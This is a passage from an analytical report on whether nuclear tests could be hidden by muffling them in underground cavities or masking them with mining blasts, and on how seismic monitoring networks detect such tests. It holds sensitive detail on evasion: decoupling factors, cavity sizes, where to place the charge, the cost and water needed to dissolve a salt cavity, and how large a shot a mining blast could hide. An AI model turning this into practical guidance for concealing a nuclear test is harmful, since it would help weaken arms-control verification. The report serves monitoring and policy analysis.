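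This number is less certain than the size of the series suggests, because only one complete recording was usable for the decoupled shot in the middle of the 2.88-metre sphere. The scientists had measured peak movements at more than 250 points, but complete recordings survived for only a few. They could check only that the peak movement on the surviving record was typical for that test. The group had earlier published a factor of 50 for the same explosion, and halved it after finding a calibration error.

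Other results from the mine compare decoupled shots with one another, so they do not depend on that one record. A charge of 0.1 tons moved the rock by about the same amount in all three spheres, as the theory predicts once a cavity is large enough. In the largest sphere, the 6-ton charge moved the rock about six times as much as the 1-ton charge, again as predicted for full decoupling. The 6-ton charge in the 4.92-metre sphere was the largest relative to the size of its cavity. This scales up to a 1 kt explosion in a sphere with a radius of 27 metres, somewhat smaller than the 32 metres that scaling from Sterling had suggested for this depth.

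The position of the charge mattered more. When the Soviet team set off a 1-ton charge one metre from the wall of the largest sphere, the decoupling factor was only about 10, probably because the explosion damaged the nearby rock. A charge of the same size in the centre of the smaller 2.88-metre sphere gave a factor of 25. To get the full benefit, a tester has to hang the device in the centre of the cavity, as the Americans did with Sterling.

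Two of the chambers in the series were elongated. One was about 6 metres long and 2 metres wide and high, and the other was about 12 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1 metre high. Each held about 25 cubic metres, the same as the smallest sphere, and a charge of 0.1 tons moved the surrounding rock about equally in all three. Kitov and colleagues concluded that the designers of the test ban's seismic monitoring would have to take elongated cavities in hard rock into account.

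However, the chambers held 25 cubic metres for a 0.1-ton explosion, about three times the volume per ton of the tightest sphere that still muffled fully. The extra room may have hidden a penalty for shape. A tester would want a long cavity to save digging, and would have an incentive to make it only just big enough. Nobody in Kirghizia tried that, and the results stop at 0.1 tons.

American researchers ran similar tests in a limestone mine near Magdalena, New Mexico, and Reinke and colleagues reported first results in 1995. The researchers set off charges of 0.1 to 4 tons in rectangular chambers of 2 by 4 by 8.5 metres. Shots with about the same ratio of charge to volume as the 1-ton Kirghizia test gave decoupling factors from 10 to 70. The chambers were open to the main tunnel through a narrow passage, so some of the gas escaped, and it is unclear how much that affected the low frequencies.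 The range includes the Soviet factor of 25, but it is so wide that it would include almost any other plausible value.

Between 1987 and 2002, seven explosions were set off in underground chambers at Älvdalen, in the Kopparberg region of Sweden. Unlike the mine experiments, they were recorded at regional distances, by the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR on arrays in Norway and Sweden. The chambers lay under about 100 metres of rock. NORSAR's *Analysis of cavity-decoupled chemical explosions* (2002) describes the shots of the 1980s as 5-ton charges of ANFO, an industrial explosive about four-fifths as powerful as TNT, in chambers of 200 and 300 cubic metres. The later four, from December 2000 onward, were in a chamber of 1,000 cubic metres. Three used 10 tons of explosive and one used 2.5 tons of TNT.

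NORSAR found that a 5-ton shot in a 300-cubic-metre chamber produced amplitudes 3 to 3.5 times those of a 10-ton shot in a 1,000-cubic-metre chamber at frequencies of 10 to 16 Hz, and 7 times at 5 Hz. The 5-ton shots damaged their chambers so badly that the operators closed them. The large chamber had only surface scratches after three 10-ton shots. The 2.5-ton shot was so faint that the arrays detected it only above 8 Hz.

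NORSAR could not say whether the 10-ton shots were fully decoupled, but the estimate it started with allows a rough answer. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that fully decoupling 1 kt in granite at a depth of 828 metres needs a spherical cavity with a radius of 20 metres. The required volume grows with yield and shrinks with depth, so at 100 metres a 10-ton shot would need about 2,800 cubic metres and a 2.5-ton shot about 700. On this estimate, the 1,000-cubic-metre chamber was big enough for the small charge but only about a third of the size needed for the large ones. The recordings are consistent with this. Between 8 and 16 Hz, the weakest 10-ton shot had six times the amplitude of the 2.5-ton shot, whereas fully decoupled explosions would have differed by a factor of four, the ratio of their charges. This agreement is only suggestive, because the mix of explosives also affected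 the signal, by up to about 40 percent in amplitude between two 10-ton shots.

There was no coupled explosion at Älvdalen, so NORSAR could not calculate a decoupling factor. It instead compared the cavity explosions with 12 surface explosions of about 20 tons each, in which the Swedish armed forces destroyed old ammunition 15 km away. The cavity explosions had very little P-wave energy at low frequencies by comparison, and their ratio of P-wave energy between 8 and 14 Hz to that between 3 and 8 Hz was about ten times higher. Theory predicts this pattern for a small source with a high corner frequency, and NORSAR proposed using it to recognise muffled explosions. But the chambers were open to their access tunnels, as at Magdalena, and NORSAR warned that the pattern might not appear with a sealed cavity, which a real tester would use to keep the radioactive gas in.

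### Nevada: Mill Yard and the P Tunnel experiments

According to the National Research Council, the United States gave decoupling experiments too low a priority after Sterling to fund another one except at very small yields. In 1985 it set off Mill Yard, a small nuclear explosion, in a hemispherical cavity in soft rock at the Nevada Test Site. The Council gives the cavity's radius inconsistently, as 32 feet (just under 10 metres) and as 11 metres. Fully decoupling 1 kt in the same rock would take a spherical cavity with a radius of about 40 metres and 96 times the volume. Three separate studies have failed to establish how far Mill Yard was decoupled. Clearing the air from the tunnel afterwards released 5.9 curies of radioactive material into the atmosphere. Two somewhat larger nuclear explosions in cavities of the same size may also have been muffled, though only slightly.

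Since the end of American nuclear testing, experimenters in Nevada have gone back to chemical explosives. The sixth shot of a series called the Source Physics Experiment was equivalent to 2.2 tons of TNT at a depth of 31 metres, according to Exchange Monitor. Its purpose was to improve the monitoring of low-yield tests in general. A later series, Physics Experiment 1, deals with decoupling directly. It has seven experiments, none using plutonium or enriched uranium, according to *Explosive evidence* (Arena, 2025), written for the Los Alamos laboratory. Three are underground chemical explosions in P Tunnel, which runs into a mesa at the test site. The plan was for one to be coupled, one partially decoupled and one fully decoupled. Each uses several tons of Composition B, a military explosive, according to *Low Yield Nuclear Monitoring Physics Experiment 1* (2025).

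The coupled shot came first, on 18 October 2023, with a charge equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT. *Seismic Observations and Aftershock Analysis from a Fully Coupled Chemical Explosion* describes the rock as layered tuff and lists the instruments, which included fibre-optic cables that sense ground movement along their whole length. Seismic stations detected the explosion from at least 250 km away, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions*. The shot gives the series a coupled baseline from the same tunnel, which the Älvdalen tests lacked.

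On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off another chemical charge in P Tunnel. NNSA (2026) said the aim was to improve the detection of decoupled explosions, and that its scientists would use the data to check their models and refine detection algorithms. The sensors included seismometers, accelerometers, infrasound and electromagnetic instruments, and weather stations. The team also released radioactive tracers, which stand in for the xenon that a real nuclear test would produce, and took gas samples to follow them. This part of the work bears on whether gas escapes from a muffled explosion. According to NNSA, the US government says China conducted a decoupled test in June 2020. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* noted that China had earlier called that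 accusation "entirely unfounded".

In October, Matthew Napoli, an NNSA deputy administrator, said in a speech in Washington that the team had prepared a very large cavity about 300 metres down, lowered a very large explosive device into it and collected an enormous amount of data, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Neither he nor the official announcement gave the size of the charge, the dimensions of the cavity or a decoupling factor. If the charge was similar to the coupled one of 2023 and the factor is between 20 and 70, regional stations would have received about the same low-frequency signal as from a coupled charge of 230 to 800 kg. It would be as useful to know how many stations detected the explosion, and at which frequencies, as to know the factor.

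### How much the experiments can settle

The table sets the experiments side by side. A dash marks a detail that is missing from the accounts above.

| Explosions in cavities | Rock and cavity | Coupled explosion for comparison | Distances recorded | Decoupling factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy, US, 1959: chemical | Salt, mined spheres | Yes, same salt | – | 100 to 120 in early reports, later about 70 |
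| Kirghizia, USSR, 1960: chemical, 0.1 to 6 tons | Limestone, spheres of radius 1.8 to 4.9 m and two long chambers | Yes, same mine | 10 to 250 m | About 25 in the centre of the 2.88 m sphere, 10 near the wall of the 4.92 m sphere |
| Sterling, US, 1966: nuclear, 0.38 kt | Salt, radius 16.7 m | Salmon, 5.3 kt | – | 72, give or take 8 |
| Azgir, USSR, 1976: nuclear, 8 to 10 kt | Salt, mean radius 37 m | 64 kt, 1971 | 2 to 2,760 km, and Canada | 12 to 16 with slope 1.0, 21 to 25 with slope 0.75 |
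| Azgir, USSR, 1975 to 1979: nuclear, 0.01 to 0.5 kt | Salt, 101,000 m³ of water | 27 kt, 1968 | 1 to 175 km, and farther for the two largest | No muffling |
| Mill Yard, US, 1985: nuclear, small | Soft rock, hemisphere of radius 10 to 11 m | – | – | Uncertain |
| Älvdalen, Sweden, 1987 to 2002: chemical, 2.5 to 10 tons | Hard rock, open chambers of 200 to 1,000 m³ | None | Regional | None measured |
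| Magdalena, US, reported 1995: chemical, 0.1 to 4 tons | Limestone, open chambers of 68 m³ | – | – | 10 to 70 |
| P Tunnel, US, 2026: chemical | Tuff, very large cavity at 300 m | 16.3 tons, 2023 | – | None released |

The case that decoupling works at yields of military interest rests mainly on Sterling, the only nuclear explosion known to have been nearly fully decoupled. A 1 kt test would be 2.6 times larger, and a 5 kt test 13 times larger. In theory, the decoupling factor should stay at about 70 if the cavity grows in proportion to the yield. This may well be right, but it has not been confirmed by experiment, because the only larger test used a cavity that was too small. Both nuclear tests that gave a decoupling factor also took place in cavities made by larger nuclear explosions. A state trying to hide its first test could not make a cavity that way without being detected. It would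 have to mine one or dissolve one out of salt, and no state is known to have set off a decoupled nuclear explosion in such a cavity. The Cowboy tests are some evidence that mined cavities would work, since they muffled explosions at least as well as Sterling did, but their charges were chemical.

No one has measured decoupling for a nuclear explosion in hard rock, so estimates have to be converted from chemical explosions. A chemical charge turns into a large mass of fairly cool gas, while a nuclear device puts the same energy into very little material at a far higher temperature, so the pressure on the cavity wall builds up differently. When Murphy and his colleagues simulated the 1-ton Kirghizia shot, their model matched the measured decoupling factor of 25 and predicted a factor of 50 to 60 for a nuclear explosion of equal yield in the same cavity. If that is right, the measured factors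 for hard rock are about half what a nuclear tester could achieve.

There are reasons to doubt that the chemical figure should be doubled. The model overestimated how fast the ground moved in Kirghizia, and the group concluded that the modeled limestone was too strong. More importantly, the same kind of simulation predicts that chemical explosions in salt should decouple less well than nuclear ones, and the measurements do not show this. The decoupling factor for Cowboy's chemical explosions was about equal to that for the nuclear Sterling shot on the later analysis, and higher on the earlier one. The comparison is imperfect because Salmon had already damaged the salt around Sterling, but not the salt used for Cowboy. Still, salt is the only rock in which both kinds of explosion have been tried, and the results do not support doubling the chemical figure.

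The National Research Council is more willing to accept the results of chemical explosions in hard rock, which gave decoupling factors of about 20 to 40. It recommends that a monitor who wants 90 percent confidence assume a factor of 40 at most. It recommends that a tester assume a factor of no more than 10 to 20 and set off no decoupled explosion above 500 tons in hard rock. The figures differ because the monitor must allow for the best muffling a tester could plausibly get, while the tester must allow for the worst.

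For the monitor, the disagreement over hard rock is fairly small. A 1 kt explosion looks like a coupled one of 25 tons if the decoupling factor is 40, and like one of 14 tons if it is 70. The difference is about a quarter of a magnitude unit, less than the half unit that separates the two magnitude-yield slopes at 10 tons. The tester faces a much wider spread. The same 1 kt device would look like 100 tons if the true factor is 10 and 17 tons if it is 60, and the tester would have to choose a yield before knowing the factor.

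## Engineering and geological surveys: whether a suitable cavity could be built and kept secret

A tester who accepts the uncertainty about muffling still needs a cavity. A 1 kt test would need an air-filled cavity of tens of thousands of cubic metres, hundreds of metres underground and kept secret from other states. Specialists who have reviewed the mining and geological records disagree about whether a state could do this, mostly for yields between 1 and 10 kt.

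William Leith of the US Geological Survey thought monitoring networks limit evasion more than geology or engineering does. His *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing* (2001) compared the cavities needed for decoupling with existing storage caverns, mines and underground power stations. It concluded that a state with suitable salt could build a cavity for tests above 10 kt, that hard rock would allow tests up to about 10 kt, and that any determined state could build a cavity for tests below about 1 kt. Lawrence Turnbull, writing in 1995 and 2002, also thought large cavities could decouple tests well above 1 kt, but considered the method impractical beyond 10 kt.

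The National Research Council's seismology subcommittee rejected this view in 2012. It argued that decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kt, with decoupling factors of 50 to 100, are not credible for the countries that concern the United States. A tester would need all of these at once: the right geology, a stable cavity, a way to dispose of brine or rock, no gas leaks, a weak enough signal and the silence of everyone involved. The subcommittee did not assign probabilities to these conditions. The main committee was more guarded, and found evasion credible below "a few kilotons" worldwide and up to a few hundred tons at well-monitored sites. The 2012 report therefore does not strictly exclude a hidden 2 kt test in a poorly monitored region.

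The two sides are partly answering different questions. Leith asked whether a state could build a suitable cavity, and said he could not cover concealment fully. The subcommittee asked whether a state could count on building one, using it and keeping it secret.

The dispute mattered politically because senators repeatedly cited poor verifiability in the October 1999 debate before rejecting the CTBT. Sykes disputed such claims in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (2000). But according to Leith, Sykes also wrote that year that it was of prime importance to settle whether decoupling is feasible in hard rock at militarily significant yields.

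### Salt

Both sides agree that thick salt is the best place for a large cavity. Salt resists a sudden load but flows slowly under steady pressure, so cracks in it tend to close. It also dissolves, so operators can hollow out a cavity by pumping fresh water down a well and bringing brine back up, a method called solution mining. The energy industry has made thousands of storage caverns in salt, and the two largest in one Texas salt dome hold 17 million cubic metres each, far more than any decoupled test would need.

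Many states, however, have little salt or none, and it is absent from the places where most of them have tested.

| Country | Salt suitable for large cavities, according to Leith | Thick salt at the test sites, according to the National Research Council |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Widespread | None at Novaya Zemlya |
| China | Widespread | None at Lop Nor |
| Iran, Iraq | Widespread | – |
| Pakistan | Limited | None at either site |
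| India | Very limited | None at Pokharan |
| Israel, Libya | Very limited | – |
| North Korea | None described | None |

Russia or China would therefore have to leave its test site to use salt. Russia also lost much of its best salt when the Soviet Union broke up, because the world's largest group of salt domes lies mainly in Kazakhstan. A salt dome is a plug of fairly pure salt that has risen through the rock above. Russia still has thick beds of salt, but the subcommittee considers them less suitable because layers of other rock run through them. Leith points to two American caverns in bedded salt, of 116,000 and 335,000 cubic metres, that appear stable.

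Eight cavities left by Soviet nuclear explosions could fully decouple tests of 1 kt or more, up to 4.2 kt, but all eight are in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan. The cavities in Russia would suit tests of at most 0.5 to 0.9 kt. Seismologists know every site where a Soviet explosion of 2 kt or more made a cavity in salt, and any signal from these sites would arouse suspicion because earthquakes hardly ever occur there. The Soviet Union also set off 15 explosions north of Astrakhan in the 1980s to make storage space for gas condensate, but most or all of those cavities closed within several years. The subcommittee's source for this was a letter from Leith.

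Dissolving a new cavity out of salt would take a great deal of water. Industry's rule of thumb is seven cubic metres of fresh water for each cubic metre of salt, or about 460,000 cubic metres for a 1 kt cavity. The subcommittee sees this as a major problem in the dry parts of Iran, Pakistan, India and north-western China. For 5 kt, the subcommittee's 73-metre cavity would need almost 40 percent less water than Leith's 86-metre cavity. The 73-metre figure may be a mistake, because an Office of Technology Assessment drawing that Leith reproduces shows the 86-metre sphere beside the Statue of Liberty, whose height the caption gives as 73 metres.

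Money would be a minor obstacle. Leith estimated that dissolving the salt would cost about $118,000 for a 1 kt cavity and $1.2 million for a 10 kt cavity, based on the cost of leaching alone at Big Hill, a US petroleum reserve site. The whole Big Hill project, including land, drilling and pipelines, cost about twelve times as much per cubic metre. Even at that rate, a 10 kt cavity would cost about $14 million, which is little for a nuclear weapons programme.

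The tester would then have to empty the cavity, because an explosion in brine is coupled to the surrounding rock. The subcommittee notes that operators have rarely replaced the brine in a very large cavern with air, and that rules forbid or discourage emptying commercial caverns because they may collapse. When operators pumped out a cavern at Kiel in Germany, part of its roof fell and it lost 11 percent of its volume. Leith regards such failures as rare. He cites two compressed-air caverns as evidence of stability. The one at Huntorf in Germany stood at atmospheric pressure for five months, and the one at McIntosh in Alabama for more than six. These examples show that a large cavern can survive being emptied, but not how its walls would respond to a nuclear explosion.

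Depth limits the choice further. Salt too near the surface may not contain the explosion, and salt too deep flows inward and closes the cavity. Leith puts the maximum depth at about 2,000 metres, and the subcommittee puts it at 880 to 1,280 metres, depending on the temperature and purity of the salt. Leith's own examples support the subcommittee's estimate. The deepest unpressurised cavern he lists as stable, in Saskatchewan, is at 1,280 metres. Another, at 1,700 to 2,000 metres, lost 40 percent of its volume in two years. However, a tester would need the cavity for only weeks or months and could tolerate more closure than a storage company.

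Iran is the hardest case for the subcommittee's claim that salt regions are easy to monitor. It has widespread salt, frequent earthquakes and an oil industry whose drilling could be an innocent explanation for activity on the ground. The subcommittee acknowledges that earthquakes occur near several Iranian salt deposits, and relies on seismic stations in surrounding countries.

### Hard rock

North Korea and the main test sites have only hard rock. Leith listed 80 underground openings that span more than 23 metres without pillars, including a 61-metre-wide ice hall that Norwegian engineers built for the 1994 Winter Olympics. From these, he judged that a cavity for 5 kt is feasible and that one for 10 kt would be rare but possible, if the tester accepted a long hall instead of a sphere. He cited 1994 cost estimates of about $2.4 million for a 1 kt cavity and $25 million to $30 million for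 a 10 kt cavity, excluding access tunnels and concealment.

The 10 kt ceiling depends heavily on Leith's assumptions. He took 20 metres as the cavity radius needed for 1 kt in granite, and Murphy's later figure of 25 metres doubles the volume needed at every yield. Leith also allowed halls eight times as long as they are wide, while the subcommittee questions shapes beyond four to one. At four to one, a hall about 35 metres wide, near the upper end of ordinary practice, would suit 5 kt on Leith's figures and 2.5 kt with Murphy's radius. Leith also assumed a depth of 828 metres throughout, but the large halls in his list whose depth he gives lie between 100 and 400 metres, where the same yield needs a larger cavity. At 400 metres, the hall that would suit 2.5 kt would suit only about 1.2 kt. Wider halls exist, so this is not a hard limit, but with these changes Leith's evidence is much closer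 to the subcommittee's view than his conclusions are.

The subcommittee doubts that long halls solve the problem. A long hall has more wall area than a sphere of the same volume, so it is more likely to meet faults and joints through which gas could escape. The explosion would also hit the nearest walls harder. Leith accepted much of the uncertainty, noting that the evidence for long cavities came mainly from calculations and from small chemical explosions in one kind of rock. He called for field tests in hard rock.

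The subcommittee has two reasons for its estimate that a cautious tester in hard rock would be limited to 0.5 kt. The first is that Leith had written that a sphere for more than 1 kt would be expensive and would need technology that few countries have, and doubling the volume needed per kiloton lowers that threshold to 0.5 kt. The second is that if the tester can count on a decoupling factor of only 10 to 20, a 500-ton explosion would produce a signal like that of a coupled explosion of 25 to 50 tons, and anything larger would be easier to detect. The construction argument is weaker, because Leith's remark applied to spheres and he proposed long halls to avoid the difficulty. The 0.5 kt figure is therefore better read as a limit on what a tester could count on hiding than on what engineers could build.

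### Keeping the gas in

A test also fails to stay secret if radioactive gas, especially xenon, reaches a detector. According to the subcommittee, a decoupled test, unlike a coupled one, does not melt the nearby rock, so the containment methods that states perfected for coupled explosions are largely irrelevant and leaks are far more likely. Cracks in hard rock, unlike those in salt, do not heal. The subcommittee adds that by 2012 detectors could find noble gases at much lower concentrations than ten years earlier.

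For evidence on gas leaks, Leith relied on past tests, nearly all of them coupled. About half of the 345 underground tests at Semipalatinsk leaked gas, as did 28 of the 42 on Novaya Zemlya. At the French site in the Pacific, 121 of 140 nuclear tests showed no sign of a leak, which Leith attributed to deeper burial. According to Leith, Soviet engineers expected and tolerated slow seepage. He took Soviet and French experience since 1970 as a sign that testers can avoid a sudden large release with some predictability. He assumed that the IMS could detect a quick release of a tenth of the gas from a 1 kt test but might miss a slow seep.

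Leith offered two further pieces of evidence that hard rock could contain a decoupled test. Vitaly Adushkin, whose institute in Moscow had advised on containing many Soviet tests, told American visitors in 2000 that he thought decoupled explosions of 1 to 10 kt could be fully contained. Leith called this speculative. In 1998 an American agency set off 100 tons of chemical explosive in a granite tunnel in Kazakhstan, which held the gas for several days without apparent leakage. A chemical charge makes vastly more gas than a nuclear one, so this was a severe test of whether the rock could hold pressure. But a leak too small to noticeably change the pressure could still release enough xenon to be detected.

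The evidence on salt favours Leith. After the Sterling test of 1966, instruments on the ground and in aircraft found no radioactivity above background, though some gas travelled up the firing cable before the crew sealed it. An abandoned salt mine would be riskier because it usually has old boreholes, and a tester would have to find and seal all of them. American officials dropped a plan to bury nuclear waste in a mine at Lyons, Kansas, partly because nobody had a complete record of its boreholes.

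No state is known to have fully decoupled a nuclear device in hard rock, so nobody has made the relevant observation there. The tracer gases that American scientists released in their Nevada cavity experiment in September 2026 may provide some evidence, although the rock at that site is tuff, not granite.

### Signs of the work

Building a cavity creates evidence before any test takes place. The subcommittee thinks excavated rock would be harder to hide than brine, and it describes the pumps and tanks at Bryan Mound, an oil-storage site in Texas, as "quite visible". Leith's survey includes a photograph of a Texas gas-storage well where little more than a wellhead shows above ground. These accounts are compatible because a finished cavern needs less equipment than one under construction. Leith's larger point is that drilling rigs and pipes are common around salt domes, which often trap oil.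 Satellite photographs of the equipment might therefore not reveal its purpose, and Leith concluded that such areas need special monitoring.

The ground above a cavity may move during construction and after the explosion. Radar satellites that pass repeatedly over the same area can measure small changes in the height of the surface, a technique called interferometric synthetic aperture radar. The subcommittee names this as a risk to the tester but does not estimate how far the surface would move above a cavity of a given size and depth. Without that estimate, it is hard to say how much the technique adds to monitoring.

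People and equipment purchases could also reveal the work. Miners, weapons scientists and the officials who use the results would all have to keep the secret, and a state that wanted a deployable weapon would probably need several tests. Leith suggested watching international sales of specialised tunnelling machinery, which many countries would have to import. The main committee stated that intelligence methods would probably reveal any attempt to dissolve cavities in the world's few suitable salt domes, but it gave no public evidence for this.

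### Hiding a test in a mine

A tester could use a mine to explain both the digging and the ground shaking. Turnbull claimed that the Soviet Union had used mines for evasive tests on the Kola Peninsula in 1972 and in Ukraine in 1979. The subcommittee answered that instruments had recorded both. The 2.1 kt Kola explosion had a magnitude of 4.6 and was detected at 47 stations, so it was not decoupled. The 0.3 kt Ukrainian explosion, in a coal mine, had a magnitude of only 3.3, which the subcommittee attributed to soft rock.

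The Ukrainian case is less reassuring than the subcommittee suggests. Seismologists published an analysis of the signal in 1993, a year after a newspaper had reported the explosion, and a recorded signal does not help much until someone recognises what caused it. The subcommittee replies that the regional arrays running in northern Europe by 1993 would have recorded the explosion much better.

To mask a test, a state would have to time it to coincide with a mining blast. American mines set off about 30 blasts of more than 50 tons every day, and a few blasts each month reach a kiloton or more. Their signals are weak for their size because of ripple firing, in which miners divide the explosive into small charges, typically of less than 100 kg, and fire them in sequence to break rock better and spare nearby structures. In the former Soviet Union, seismologists found that most such blasts produced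 signals 30 to 100 times smaller than those from a single charge of the same total size. A nuclear device releases its energy all at once, so its signal tends to stand out.

In 1993, Smith combined records of mine blasts with records of single explosions and concluded that a hidden shot must not exceed about 10 percent of the total explosive. The subcommittee applied this rule to the largest routine mining signals, at about mb 3.9. It equated these with single coupled explosions of 200 tons in stable rock and 600 tons in tectonically active regions, which limits the hidden shot to 20 to 60 tons. The subcommittee says it used a magnitude-yield slope of 1.0, but that slope gives 280 and 710 tons, and so a limit of 28 to 71 tons. The subcommittee's round numbers are closer to what a slope of 0.75 gives.

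The 2012 report also gives limits of 10 to 50 tons, from the main committee, and "a few hundred tons", in the subcommittee's own summary. The larger figure probably comes from taking 10 percent of the explosive in a blast of several kilotons, instead of 10 percent of the yield that its weak signal implies. That is the more literal reading of Smith's rule, but the lower figures are more credible, because a coupled 200-ton shot in stable rock would have a magnitude of about 3.75, nearly as large as the biggest mining signals.

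Few mines produce signals large enough to hide even that much. In the CTBTO's bulletins for 2007 and 2008, the subcommittee identified six regions with routine blasts above mb 3.5, two in Russia and one each in the United States, Mauritania, Kazakhstan and Australia. It recognised the blasts because they happened only in daylight. The largest blasts take place in surface mines, while a nuclear device has to be deep underground to contain its debris, so a tester would need both kinds of mining in one place. Frequent blasting also gives seismologists many normal signals to compare with a suspicious one.

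Leith was more worried about natural failures in deep mines. Rockbursts, in which highly stressed rock breaks suddenly, can exceed magnitude 5, and he cited evidence that mining practice can often control their size and timing. The subcommittee says nobody can predict the size or timing of rockbursts well enough to use them as cover. It adds that seismologists can tell a collapse from an explosion because the rock moves inward instead of outward. But that method classifies a single event, and it does not show whether analysts would notice a small explosion during a much larger collapse.

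## Network performance: how estimates of the detection threshold have changed

A muffled or masked test stays secret only if its remaining signal is too small for a seismic network to record or for analysts to recognise. The latest official figure for that limit comes from Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO. In a statement published on 6 February 2026, he said the IMS can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more (CTBTO 2026). Eleven days later, in another statement, he used the same figure for identifying events that look like nuclear tests, which is a harder task (CTBTO 2026).

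In October 2025, Floyd said that the system would detect "any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025). But by April 2026 he was telling reporters in New York that confidence in detection was far lower below 500 tons, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. In an interview with Kommersant during the Namibian inspection exercise, he said that the system's designers had aimed for a threshold of 1,000 tons and that he expected further improvement. He added that the system would never record explosions close to zero yield, because it was not designed to.

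### The estimates since 1959

Published thresholds measure different things, and writers often confuse them. The table gives the thresholds for detection and identification, and the largest test that a state might hide by muffling or masking it. This last figure depends on judgements about digging and secrecy as well as on instruments. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Date and source | Network | Detection of coupled explosions | Identification | Largest test that evasion might hide |
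|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959, Berkner's panel | The Geneva control system, never built | 5 kt | – | 50 kt if a cavity muffled the signal tenfold, 3,500 kt at the theoretical factor of 700 that the panel cited for hard rock |
| 1988, Office of Technology Assessment | Hypothetical stations outside the Soviet Union | Below 1 kt | About 1 kt | Up to 10 kt, or about 5 kt with stations inside the country and limits on chemical blasts |
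| 2002, National Academy of Sciences | Planned IMS with all 50 primary stations | 30 to 60 tons in most of Europe, Asia and North Africa | About the same with regional signals, half a magnitude unit higher with distant ones | 1 or 2 kt |
| 2012, National Research Council | IMS with 38 primary stations | 90 to 220 tons in Europe, Asia and North Africa, 220 to 560 tons worldwide | Similar to detection in many regions, higher in parts of the Middle East | A few kilotons, or a few hundred tons at well-monitored sites |
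| 2012, National Research Council | Regional monitoring of countries that concern the United States | About 20 tons, or 5 tons at test sites | – | – |
| 2026, CTBTO | IMS with 307 of 337 facilities certified | 500 tons | 500 tons | – |

The 50 kt in the first row is 5 kt multiplied by the tenfold muffling that the panel formally accepted. The experts the Office of Technology Assessment consulted in 1988 gave evasion figures from 1 to 10 kt. They disagreed about which restrictions the Soviet Union would accept, how much high-frequency recording would help, and how much the risk of exposure would deter a tester.

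The 2026 estimate of the detection threshold is about ten times the 2002 estimate, although the network has far more stations. Most of the rise comes from differences in what the estimates describe. The Academy's panel calculated what the finished network would achieve in well-covered regions, in hard rock, and used yields between those that the two magnitude-yield slopes give. Its 30 to 60 tons correspond to magnitudes of about 3.0 to 3.25. The Council measured the unfinished network in late 2007 and found a threshold of mb 3.4 in the same regions. It expected the missing stations to lower that by 0.1 or 0.2 in Asia, which would bring the threshold there to about 60 or 70 tons in stable rock. In magnitude, the Academy's and the Council's estimates are close.

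Floyd's 500 tons is a worldwide figure, close to the 560 tons that the Council calculated for its worldwide threshold of mb 3.8 in the least favourable rock. The CTBTO's statements do not explain how the figure was derived, but the match suggests that Floyd quotes a detection limit that his organisation can justify anywhere on Earth. In stable rock, a 500-ton explosion would have a magnitude of about 4.15, well above the threshold that the Council reported for Europe and Asia. The 2026 statements are therefore poor evidence that a 300-ton test in western China, for example, would go unrecorded.

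The estimates in the evasion column fell from tens of kilotons in 1959 to 1 or 2 kilotons in 2002. They have hardly changed since, although detection has improved. The Council found little new technical information on decoupling between 2002 and 2012.

### Regional stations, arrays and high frequencies

The largest gain came from recording signals closer to the source. Until the late 1980s, the United States monitored foreign tests mostly with teleseismic signals. The IMS designers drew on this experience when they set a goal of about 1 kt, which the treaty does not formally specify. They also placed the stations close enough together to receive regional waves, but the network's sensitivity well below 1 kt became apparent only when it began operating. The Council estimated in 2012 that regional signals had made monitoring up to ten times more sensitive in many continental areas. Seismologists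 have also improved their models of the crust under Europe and Asia, so they can now locate small events there to within 1,000 square kilometres, even in areas where no earlier event had provided calibration.

Arrays lower the threshold differently, by combining recordings from many instruments. A signal from one direction reaches the instruments in a predictable order, so analysts can align the recordings and add them up. The signal grows in the sum, while random noise partly cancels. In theory, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by the square root of the number of instruments, so 25 instruments would improve it fivefold, equivalent to 0.7 magnitude units. Kitov (2026), in *Seismic noise suppression*, puts the potential gain at fivefold or more but notes that real noise is never fully random. Some of it crosses the array as regular waves and remains after the recordings are added.

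A Norwegian array called NORESS demonstrated the method on 11 July 1985, when it recorded a 250-ton Soviet test at Semipalatinsk from 3,800 km away. The signal was about 30 times stronger than the noise, so the array could have detected a much smaller explosion at that distance.

In the 1980s, seismologists disagreed about how much high-frequency recording would improve monitoring. In 1986, Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey, Charles Archambeau and E. Cranswick argued that it would let a network identify much smaller explosions than most estimates implied. They included tests muffled in cavities, because a cavity suppresses high frequencies less than low ones. Critics doubted that the signals would travel as well elsewhere. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the two sides disagreed over how far American experience and a few measurements near the Soviet test site applied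 to the Soviet Union as a whole. Evernden and Archambeau both took part in the Office's workshops, but the dispute remained unsettled, and the Office expected it to last until seismologists had collected regional recordings from many more parts of the country. The Office reported general agreement that frequencies above those in routine use gave good data and were worth exploring.

For coupled explosions, later experience has largely supported Evernden. Comparing P and S waves at high frequency became the standard way to identify small events, and by 2012 the National Research Council cited examples of explosions as small as a few tons. The critics were right that the method works less well in some regions, such as parts of the Middle East. There is much less evidence about muffled tests, because the two nuclear explosions that provided a decoupling factor took place in 1966 and 1976, before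 modern regional arrays existed.

The use of high frequencies also weakened a third method of evasion, firing a test just after an earthquake so that the larger signal hides it. In 1984 a Norwegian station recorded a large earthquake in the eastern Soviet Union and, about a minute later, a Soviet test of roughly half a kiloton. The explosion was invisible in the usual low-frequency record but stood out clearly when analysts filtered the data to keep only high frequencies.

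Kitov writes that the IMS is effectively blind for several minutes after a very large earthquake, over an area that can be thousands of kilometres across. A National Academy of Sciences panel was more confident in 2002, writing that even the largest earthquake does not reliably mask regional waves. Kitov was describing the search for aftershocks in the earthquake's own region, where noise and signal look alike, while the panel had in mind a distant earthquake and a station near the test. In either case, a tester would have to keep a device ready for months and then decide within minutes whether an earthquake was suitable.

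### Cross-correlation and statistical classifiers

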